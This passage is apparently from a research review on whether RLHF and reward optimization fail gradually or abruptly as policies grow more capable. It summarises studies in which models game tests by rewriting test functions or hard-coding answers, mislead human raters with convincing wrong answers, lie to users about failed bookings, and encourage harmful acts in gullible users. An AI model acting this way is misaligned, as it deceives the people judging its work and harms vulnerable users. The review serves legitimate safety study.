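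Wentworth disagreed, arguing that the connection between a bribe and a label is easy to learn, and even easier for a model trained on internet text. Davis agreed that the idea was easy to come up with. When he asked GPT-4 for ways to get good ratings, bribery was seventh on its list of eight. But GPT-4 did not try to bribe its raters, which suggested to him that a model that can suggest a strategy won't necessarily use it.

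Wentworth explained this by saying that bribes and threats don't work very well. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which people tried to talk a partner into opening a clenched fist. Only two succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. He expects models to exploit raters with similar tricks, which are hard to notice.

They also disagreed about the KL penalty. Davis argued that threatening or bribing raters would move a policy far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages. Wentworth answered that nobody had derived any of the comforting conclusions from a bound on KL divergence. According to another comment, web text contains plenty of threats and promises, so they are not especially unlikely under the starting policy.

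The two-answer example shows why the starting probability matters. If the starting policy gives the deceptive answer once in a million times, then with λ = 0.01 the trained policy gives it more than half the time only once p reaches 0.94. With λ = 0.02, it never does at any p. If the starting probability is one in a hundred, the trained policy switches at p = 0.85 with λ = 0.01 and at p = 0.89 with λ = 0.02. The penalty therefore protects well against tricks that the starting policy would almost never use, but much less well against tricks it learned from ordinary text.

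Davis then cited the overoptimization curve from Stiennon and colleagues, where people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, and the finding by Gao and colleagues that policy size made little difference. He was most hopeful because such experiments were possible at all. Researchers could study these systems before they became dangerous, and the cycle of building, testing and fixing had not failed yet.

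Wentworth asked how Davis would know if it had. People had judged the summaries, so the experiment could not reveal cases where people's judgments were wrong. He listed some failures that the ratings would miss:

- A model repeats a falsehood that its raters believe, even though it has read enough expert papers to know better.
- It invents citations, because detailed citations impress raters who have no time to check them.
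- It recommends options that work well at first and do great harm decades later, as leaded gasoline did.

Wentworth is right about the experiment, but his examples don't support a sudden collapse either. All of them could get worse gradually, and a policy could learn them by trial and error without modelling anyone.

### Do stronger learners copy their teachers' mistakes?

In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia also cites experiments in which a network learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the noise is spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct digit gets three of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets two, so the correct one is still the most common. She asks why biased human ratings would cause more than a small loss of performance.

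Wentworth replied that the researchers had always kept the correct label at least as common as any other. In their tests with biased noise, accuracy was close to 90% when the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong label, and about 50% when the most common wrong label was equally common. He expected accuracy to fall almost to zero if the wrong label became more common than the correct one. Another commenter objected that accuracy had started to fall earlier than this explanation predicts.

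These results show that a small change in the labels can cause a large drop in accuracy, even in a network that doesn't model people. Part of the sharpness comes from counting only the network's top answer. If the network's probability for the correct digit falls from 51% to 49%, its top answer can change from right to wrong. The drop occurs as the labels get worse, not as the network gets more capable, so it doesn't test the threshold claim.

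OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization comes closer. The researchers trained strong models on labels from a weaker model and scored them against correct answers, so the experiment could detect the labeller's mistakes. By Wentworth's rough estimate from the results on language tasks, the weak model was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the strong model disagreed with it about 10% of the time, which accounts for 6 percentage points of error. When it was wrong, the strong model agreed with it about 70% of the time, which accounts for another 28. Wentworth concluded that copying the weak model's mistakes was already the main thing limiting the strong model's performance.

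Two replies weakened this conclusion. The models might share some mistakes without copying, because some questions are hard for both, so the 28 points may include independent errors as well as copied ones. Larger strong models also agreed with the weak model's mistakes less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capability mainly helped a model learn its teacher's errors.

However, the person who made the point about shared mistakes also noted an appendix in which the strong model copied many of the weak model's errors when they were easy to predict, and the threshold claim is about predictable errors. The experiment also trained models to imitate labels, whereas RLHF rewards a policy for finding answers that score well. A model that ignores a labeller's mistakes when it imitates might still exploit them when it is rewarded for doing so.

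### Schulman's case for small steps

John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 experiment, accepted in a forum discussion that capabilities sometimes emerge abruptly. He still thought that deploying models in stages, with the stakes rising gradually, was much safer than giving a new model an unprecedented, high-stakes job. He suggested that developers could slowly increase the amount of work an AI does without close supervision, or raise the KL divergence between the new policy and a policy known to be safe in small steps.

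One objection was that careful developers would have little time to do anything useful before a less careful company built a dangerous system. Schulman answered that they could use the time for safety research and for setting up regulators and monitoring. Another objection was that powerful optimization would break any system that relied on a flawed rater. He replied that developers can make raters less flawed by splitting tasks into parts that are easier to judge and by giving raters critiques written by models. He added that as models need fewer examples to learn, developers can also rely more on skilled, carefully chosen raters.

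A third objection, specific to the KL proposal, was that a limit on KL divergence might contain random changes but not an optimizer, because every safe policy may have an unsafe one close to it. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like a safe policy on all but one prompt in 10,000. On that prompt, it always gives an answer that the safe policy would give once in a billion times. The KL divergence on that prompt is 20.7 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.002 nats. A developer who raised the limit in steps of a tenth of a nat would allow this policy at the first step.

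The KL proposal also controls optimization pressure but not capability. A larger model may gain the ability to model its raters before anyone optimizes it against a reward, and keeping it close to its starting policy would not remove that ability. Gradually increasing the unsupervised work an AI does is more promising, since it limits the damage while people look for problems. But both proposals work only if somebody can recognize a bad result. Better raters would help with this and are the strongest part of Schulman's answer.

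OpenAI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, says it once imagined advanced AI arriving in a single discontinuous moment, and that it held back GPT-2 for this reason. It now sees a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Whether this works depends on whether human feedback fails gradually or abruptly. If a threshold lies between two systems, the weaker one may show no sign of it. Smaller steps between systems would let developers stop sooner after crossing the threshold, provided they noticed.

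### How much a smooth curve can confirm

Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. Suppose someone thinks gradual and abrupt failure are equally likely. They think a small policy has a 95% chance of producing a smooth curve if failure is gradual and a 90% chance if failure is abrupt, since a small policy would probably be below the threshold for abrupt failure. Seeing a smooth curve from a small policy should raise their confidence in gradual failure from 50% to 51%.

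More such curves would add little evidence against a threshold, because a lack of rater modelling would explain all of them. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies. Doomimir makes a related point about a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back. If he repaid it to win trust for a larger loan, the repayment is not evidence that he is honest.

Using larger policies would not have made the 2022 experiment a test of the threshold claim, because its design excluded rater error. A policy that predicted the gold model's scores perfectly and chose its outputs accordingly would earn the highest possible gold reward. A very capable policy might still collapse by exploiting the proxy, but that failure would come from reward-model error, not rater error.

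Smooth results from more capable policies would be stronger evidence against a threshold, provided the experiment allowed for rater error. Someone might start out 50% confident that a threshold exists and think it equally likely to be at any of ten steps spanning the range of possible capabilities. Seeing no collapse over the first two steps should lower their confidence to 44%, and seeing none over the first eight should lower it to 17%. This works only if people who believe in a threshold say roughly where it might be, because no experiment could count against their view if they moved the threshold upward after every smooth result.

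The existing curves count against the more extreme view that every policy fails catastrophically under mild optimization, but the threshold claim doesn't predict that.

### A test that could separate the two views

A better test would keep the rater fixed and vary the policy, from models weaker than the rater to models much stronger. It would also need a gold judgment better than the rater's. A small model could stand in for the rater while people supplied the correct answers, as in the weak-to-strong work. Alternatively, hurried reviewers could rate code in which experts had already found the vulnerabilities.

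| As the policy becomes more capable | If failure is gradual | If there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's score | Rises or levels off | Keeps rising while true quality collapses |
| Gold judgment | Changes steadily, so small policies predict the results of larger ones | Follows the early trend, then falls steeply |
| Use of the rater's predictable errors | Grows steadily, if at all | Increases sharply where the gold judgment falls |
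| Gold judgment when the rater's errors are random | Somewhat better | No steep fall |

Wentworth's hidden failure would look gradual in this test. The gap between the rater's score and the gold judgment would widen steadily, and only someone with access to the gold judgment could see it.

A sudden fall could have other causes, such as unstable training, so researchers could compare it with a run that has the same number of wrong ratings but makes the errors random. If rater modelling causes the fall, the fall should disappear in that run, because the policy would have no pattern of errors to predict. Researchers could also switch to a rater with different predictable errors and see whether the policy's bad answers change to match.

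Researchers would need to run the test at several levels of optimization pressure, since the same policies can fail gradually at one level and abruptly at another. They would also need closely spaced policies. If one model is ten times the size of the next and does much worse, the decline between them could be either gradual or abrupt. Checkpoints saved during a single model's training could provide intermediate policies. A continuous measure of quality would avoid the artificial sharpness that comes from scoring only the top answer, and results for individual prompts would help to reveal abrupt failures that averages hide.

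One participant in the discussion expected performance on typical tasks to level off rather than fall if raters judged each step of the work and developers stopped training at the right moment. But he thought smarter models would probably end up performing worse, even with careful stopping, if they were rewarded for outcomes in games that contain exploits. He also suggested that performance could fall as models grow because the ability to predict rater errors and the ability to do the task might each follow an S-shaped curve, with different midpoints and slopes. The test should therefore report the best result each policy reaches as well as its final one. Using the gold judgment to choose the stopping point would make the training look safer than it is, because developers in practice have only the ratings.

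A smooth result would count heavily against the threshold claim only if the strongest policies could clearly predict the rater's errors and had a chance to exploit them. Even then, fooling a small model may be much easier or harder than fooling a person. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could try to produce dangerous problems early to study them, but they would have to foresee which problems to look for. He expects some to appear only when a system really could defeat its creators, a condition that no safe experiment can include.

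## Experiments in which true reward fell suddenly

The smooth curves for learned reward models come mostly from optimizing a single policy harder. Pan and colleagues instead trained policies of many sizes on the same flawed rewards, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply between one size and the next. This is probably the clearest evidence that failure can be abrupt as capability increases, although the experiment involved no human feedback. Later experiments with language models also produced steep falls, but most varied something other than capability.

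### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote the true rewards by hand, along with nine proxies that were wrong in known ways. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with a related one, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system. The researchers trained policies on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

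| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
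| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, and the policies typically began to behave differently at the same point.

In the case where the policy was rewarded for average speed instead of commute time, it controls a car on an on-ramp, and simulated human drivers control the traffic on the main road. Small policies merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp permanently. Average speed rises because the main road has far more cars, and they no longer slow down for the merging car. But the average commute gets longer because the stopped car never finishes its trip.

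Average speed can rise even as the average trip gets longer. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch drive at 25 metres per second if another car merges at 20, and at 28 if it stays on the ramp. If the car merges, the average speed is 24.8 metres per second and the average trip takes 40.5 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for five minutes, the average speed is 26.7 metres per second, but the average trip takes at least 48.3 seconds. The waiting car's speed stays at zero, so a longer wait adds to the average trip time without lowering the average speed any further.

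The change was probably sudden because merging and stopping are different strategies, with few useful ones in between. The COVID-19 case also involved a new strategy, in which larger policy networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much strain. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues count it as a loss because people may resent restrictions when they can't see the need for them.

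In the insulin experiment, true reward fell as policies got larger, but without a phase transition. The larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. The true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger policies used more than that for each visit they avoided. A richer patient might accept the extra cost, so whether this is a failure depends on whose preferences the true reward represents.

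Greater capability sometimes helped. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger policies flew better, passed more checkpoints and raised the game score. With the other Riverraid proxy, the researchers recorded no fall in true reward as policies grew, but longer training lowered it after an initial rise, so the harm from a flawed reward can depend on whether policy size or training time increases.

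These results are a good reason not to assume that a trend among weak policies will continue among strong ones. They provide less support for the threshold claim. The policies were small networks, and the one the researchers treated as trustworthy in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. The policies trained on a formula, so there was no rater to model. True reward still fell abruptly, so a sudden fall is not in itself evidence of rater modelling. The four transitions in nine cases can't be used to estimate how common such falls are, because the researchers chose the proxies and set no numerical cutoff for how steep a fall had to be to count as a transition.

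### Language models that returned to cheating

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The researchers also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs with different random seeds. For about the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but still failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. Between about step 10 and step 25, they mostly went back to honest attempts, few of which succeeded. Then they rewrote the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass, and this strategy dominated the rest of training.

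After 200 steps, Phi cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. When the researchers removed access to the tests, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest work earned too little. They first tested this with easier problems. Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, went back to cheating. They then limited how many correct solutions out of 256 attempts could influence each training step, with limits from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, both models returned to cheating sooner.

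The training algorithm helps to explain this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same prompt, 16 in this experiment, and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. Suppose every answer compiles and one cheats successfully. If no other answer passes, the cheating answer is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If seven honest answers also pass, it is only one standard deviation above average, and each honest answer gets as much reinforcement as the cheating one.

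This collapse happened during training, which can increase both optimization pressure and capability. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing solution looks like during the honest phase, which helped them cheat better later. They provide little evidence about model size. In a follow-up with Qwen3 models, the 4-billion-parameter version was cheating 79.0% of the time by the end, and the 8-billion-parameter version 75.2%.

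Wu and Tang also looked for signs of what the models were representing when they cheated. They compared the models' internal activations on pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept, and used the average difference as a measure of that concept. A measure of taking shortcuts closely tracked the cheating. Measures of deception and of awareness of being evaluated tracked it less closely and less consistently. They conclude that the models represented cheating mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. If they are right, the collapse did not depend much on modelling an evaluator. The models also had no person to fool, since they could replace the tests.

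Wu and Tang cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) in support of the view that learning to cheat can lead to broader misalignment. Their own experiment measured only coding. Phi scored 57.3% on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, after training with access to the tests and 68.2% after training without it.

### Steep falls as training continues

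In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.00725 nats. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7% after all 476 steps.

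The tiny KL divergence, 0.00725 nats, probably understates how much the policy had changed when it collapsed. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(KL/2), which here is 6 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 17. Chance could account for part of the difference, since the fall amounts to only 14 questions in a single training run. The training log may also have averaged the divergence over tokens, as is common with GRPO, instead of summing it over each answer. With 140 tokens per answer, the total would then be about 1 nat, which is not unusually small.

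The policy mostly stopped giving answers in the required format. The share of responses with a readable yes or no fell from 90% to 11%, and this drop accounts for the whole loss of accuracy. The instructions required the answer on the last line, but the proxy rewarded responses too long for the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy learned to avoid giving a yes or no or reached the limit before answering. Testing the policy with a higher limit would settle the question.

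The collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) is closer to a failure of human feedback, because the reward came from a model that could be wrong. The researchers kept training a policy long after its accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator rewarded. This is evidence that heavy optimization against a fallible evaluator can make accuracy fall abruptly. Because the fall occurred as a single policy trained for longer, it doesn't show at what level of capability such falls begin.

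Cheating does not always make true reward fall. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward levelled off when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began to cheat, but it dropped when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B did.

### Stronger models with smaller gaps

More capable models can also do better on an imperfect measure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a hidden set of tests that combined them. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and a hidden one might require it to join them and group the results in one query. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on the two sets.

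Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates. This trend is the opposite of what Pan and colleagues saw in their five harmful cases. Even the strongest models here had some gap, but they showed no sign of a collapse.

However, the gap reflects incompetence as well as cheating. Most failures involved features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. A weak model that can't build a working database will have a large gap even if it never cheats. The smaller gaps therefore show that stronger models write better programs, but those models aren't necessarily less likely to exploit a test.

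Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one extreme case OpenAI's Codex agent, asked to write a C compiler, used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because its visible score was higher, so the hidden score fell from 43% to zero without any change in the model.

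Longer tasks also had larger gaps. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More searching did not reliably close the gap and often widened it in the worst cases.

These results are consistent with Wu and Tang's experiment on easier problems. A more capable model is more likely to succeed honestly, which reduces the advantage of cheating, but it can also find exploits more easily. Which effect is larger may depend on how hard the task is for the model. A model that behaves well on tasks it can do may still cheat on tasks it can't, so its behaviour could get worse when developers assign it harder work, even if they haven't changed the model.

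### How the metric and the axis affect the shape

The way researchers measure a change can make it look more sudden than it is. The main dispute about this concerns abilities that appear, not performance that collapses. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that models perform some tasks at close to chance until they reach a critical scale and then do much better, a pattern it also calls a phase transition. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps mostly come from the choice of metric.

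Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its parts are right. If each part is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is correct with probability pᴸ. A gradual decline in p can therefore look like a collapse when only whole answers are scored. With 50 parts, for example, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the probability of a correct answer from about 0.61 to 0.08.

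| Chance that each part is right | Average number of wrong parts | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 97% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size when every digit had to be right, but the same answers improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong digits. On a larger test set, small models that had seemed unable to do the task performed slightly above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics.

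The legal experiment shows how much the metric matters. Accuracy on the larger test set fell by 43 percentage points. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a correctness score, not used in training, that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The average score on the same answers fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035, a drop that would hardly show on a graph, because the policy had been right only slightly more often than wrong.

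The choice of axis can also change the shape of the curve. In the legal experiment, accuracy fell by 6 points between steps 15 and 30 and by 11 points between steps 30 and 45, so the decline seems to speed up when plotted against training steps. But it seems to slow down when plotted against KL divergence, because the logged KL divergence rose by about 0.001 nats during the first fall and about 0.005 nats during the second.

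Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that don't disappear when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models and compared their performance with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size. On four of 12 datasets, performance stayed near chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2. Two of those four consisted of exam questions, and on these the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers.

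Performance in that study rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bent rather than jumped. Extrapolating from the flat part would still have missed the rise. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, which are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that even when the average over many training runs changes gradually, a jump can still appear as a split between runs with different random seeds.

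*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone claims a jump, including using a continuous score, separating easy tasks from hard ones, and looking for internal changes that come first. The falls that Pan and colleagues found pass the first check fairly well. Commute time is continuous, and the policy visibly changed what it did with the car. But an all-or-nothing metric is sometimes the right one. If a single error makes a program useless, a sudden fall in the number of flawless programs is a real loss, even if the errors accumulated gradually.

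### Whether the falls gave any warning

Pan and colleagues write that their phase transitions came with little warning. In every case except the merging task, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated when the policy exploited the difference between them, so a developer who checked the correlation would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers also tested whether they could detect a harmful policy by comparing it with a trusted one. Three detectors scored how differently the two policies acted, and the researchers measured how often each detector gave a harmful policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detectors achieved 53%, 55% and 71% on the merging task, and between 45% and 88% on the COVID-19 task. Each did poorly on at least one task. Even a good detector of this kind can recognize a harmful policy only after that policy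 has been trained.

Wu and Tang's models began trying to rewrite the tests at the first training step, which was an obvious warning. But the attempts then became less common for about 15 steps. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that training had fixed the problem, just before the models began to cheat successfully.

Internal measurements may reveal a problem sooner. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed policies during training for signs that they had internalized the proxy reward. On average, the score from these probes passed 0.35 at about step 124, and the rate of cheating reached 25% about 40 steps later. The score also helped predict future cheating in policies that still rarely cheated. Forty steps is enough time to stop a run, but a developer would need to know the right cutoff in advance, and the 0.35 figure only describes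 these runs.

Predicting the onset before training starts is harder. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting policy can begin to cheat at very different times under different training set-ups, and that a policy that rarely cheats at first may quickly learn to do so. The timing also depends on the type of exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies tended to exploit a judge's preferences about tone and word choice early in training, and to start praising their own answers later. An early check that finds no exploits is therefore weak evidence that none will appear.

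The training reward is an unreliable indicator of a drop in true performance. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The score therefore rose close to its maximum along with the proxy and stopped being informative. Average response length was a simpler sign, growing from 136 tokens to nearly the 256-token limit.

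A small number of trusted answers can be much more useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. This works only where someone knows the correct answer, and according to the threshold claim, that will stop being the case as policies become more capable than their raters.

Most of these warnings also appeared within a single training run, where researchers can compare checkpoints a few steps apart. A developer who moves from one model to a much larger one has no such series of checkpoints. None of these experiments showed that measurements on small policies can predict the size at which a larger policy will fail.

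## Experiments and incidents in which models exploit the rater

In most of the sudden falls described so far, the policies exploited formulas and test files, so the falls did not depend on rater modelling. Several studies and incidents involve raters who make predictable mistakes, so they come closer to testing the threshold claim. But in most of them it is hard to tell whether the policy modelled its rater or only learned habits that the rater's mistakes had rewarded.

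A policy that has learned a habit can behave the same way as one that uses a representation of its rater. Suppose raters give high marks to confident answers. Training could make a policy sound confident out of habit with everyone, including a user who has just said that he hates a confident tone. A policy that used a representation of its rater would change its tone for this user. The most useful experiments therefore change the rater, or what the policy has learned about the rater, and check whether the policy's behaviour changes to match.

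### People who approved wrong answers

The summarization experiments had human raters but no independent way to tell when the raters were wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the policy wrote solutions to algorithmic problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

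The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

The training did not use these raters' verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the proxy reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

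| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the policies hardly became more accurate. With the specialized reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions.

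The raters had not become careless. The ten who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of them still made more mistakes.

After training, the policies' wrong answers were harder for raters to detect. Before training, a policy might start by defending one choice and end up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programs became more tangled, so raters relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program. But it passed every test the rater wrote, while the original policy's program failed the first one.

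Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write, which would be rater modelling. A simpler explanation also fits, because training rewarded any program that handled the two simplest tests, and people tend to write simple tests. A policy that got better at simple inputs and neglected difficult ones would fool people without modelling the raters. Similarly, a policy could learn to quote statistics because quoting them had earned a higher score.

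As a check, the researchers also trained policies on the correct answers. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. This is good evidence that policies can learn to exploit people's errors through ordinary training. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, people could see that the garbled summaries were bad despite their high proxy reward. Here, the policies trained on the flawed reward fooled people whose judgments had never been used to train them.

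The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. On the new policy, the probe did little better than guessing. The policy may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

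The researchers measured each policy only once before training and once after, so the experiment does not show how approval changed during training. A rise in approval of wrong answers from 41% to 65% could have been steady or could have come in the last few steps. The researchers also used only one size of model for each task and did not vary the raters' ability. They note that more or less skilled people might give different results.

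### A few gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing that a policy adapts to its rater. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the policy talked to these users, and training then made conversations like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. The next round started with the updated policy.

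In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for help booking a ticket. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and the user tends to give negative feedback if the assistant mentions it. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. In another scenario, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward it for agreeing. The policy learned to encourage them. The starting model had been through safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

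It is not very surprising that a policy learns to please users who all reward the same bad advice, so the researchers reran the therapy scenario with only 2% of the users rewarding harmful encouragement. The conversation prompts included some background on each user, and the background for the gullible 2% implied that they depended heavily on the therapist and were easy to persuade. The trained policy encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the others appropriate advice. Its answers also differed for two test users whose descriptions were almost identical except for these traits.

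The policy was clearly using information about its rater, but it could do this without much of a model of the rater, using only a rule that linked certain descriptions with encouragement. The targeting also appeared when the background did not say that the users were gullible, which suggests that training can attach the behaviour to almost any cue that separates the two groups. A harder test would introduce users with a weakness that was absent from training. If the policy exploited that weakness without further training, a fixed rule could not explain the result.

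Williams and colleagues also gave a hidden scratchpad to a policy trained with users of whom 10% were gullible, and read its reasoning. The policy nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often proposed to manipulate or deceive users for their own good. In rare cases, it gave a harmful motive without claiming to help the user. The policy had not written out its reasoning during training, so these passages may be justifications for a habit it had already learned. The researchers say it is hard to draw firm conclusions from them.

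Targeting can also hide a failure on a plot of average gold reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality stays at 0.9 for ordinary users but falls to 0.1 for the gullible 2%. The average falls only from 0.9 to 0.884, so the collapse would be almost invisible on the plot, however abrupt it was for the people affected. Public benchmarks had the same problem. When 2% of the users were gullible, the trained policy's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the starting model's.

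Adding safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training set, but it did improve the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is a small example of Wentworth's warning that training against visible problems can leave the less visible ones.

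The researchers repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour increased significantly in these too, so the effect is not peculiar to one model. These results don't show that larger models exploit their raters more, because the researchers tuned the training less carefully for the Gemma models and treat the results as a lower bound. The harm seems to have started early and grown over several rounds of training.

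A policy trained on feedback from paid raters usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only the mistakes that raters tend to share. The main exception they give is when raters converse with the model, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because a conversation can reveal something about the rater.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

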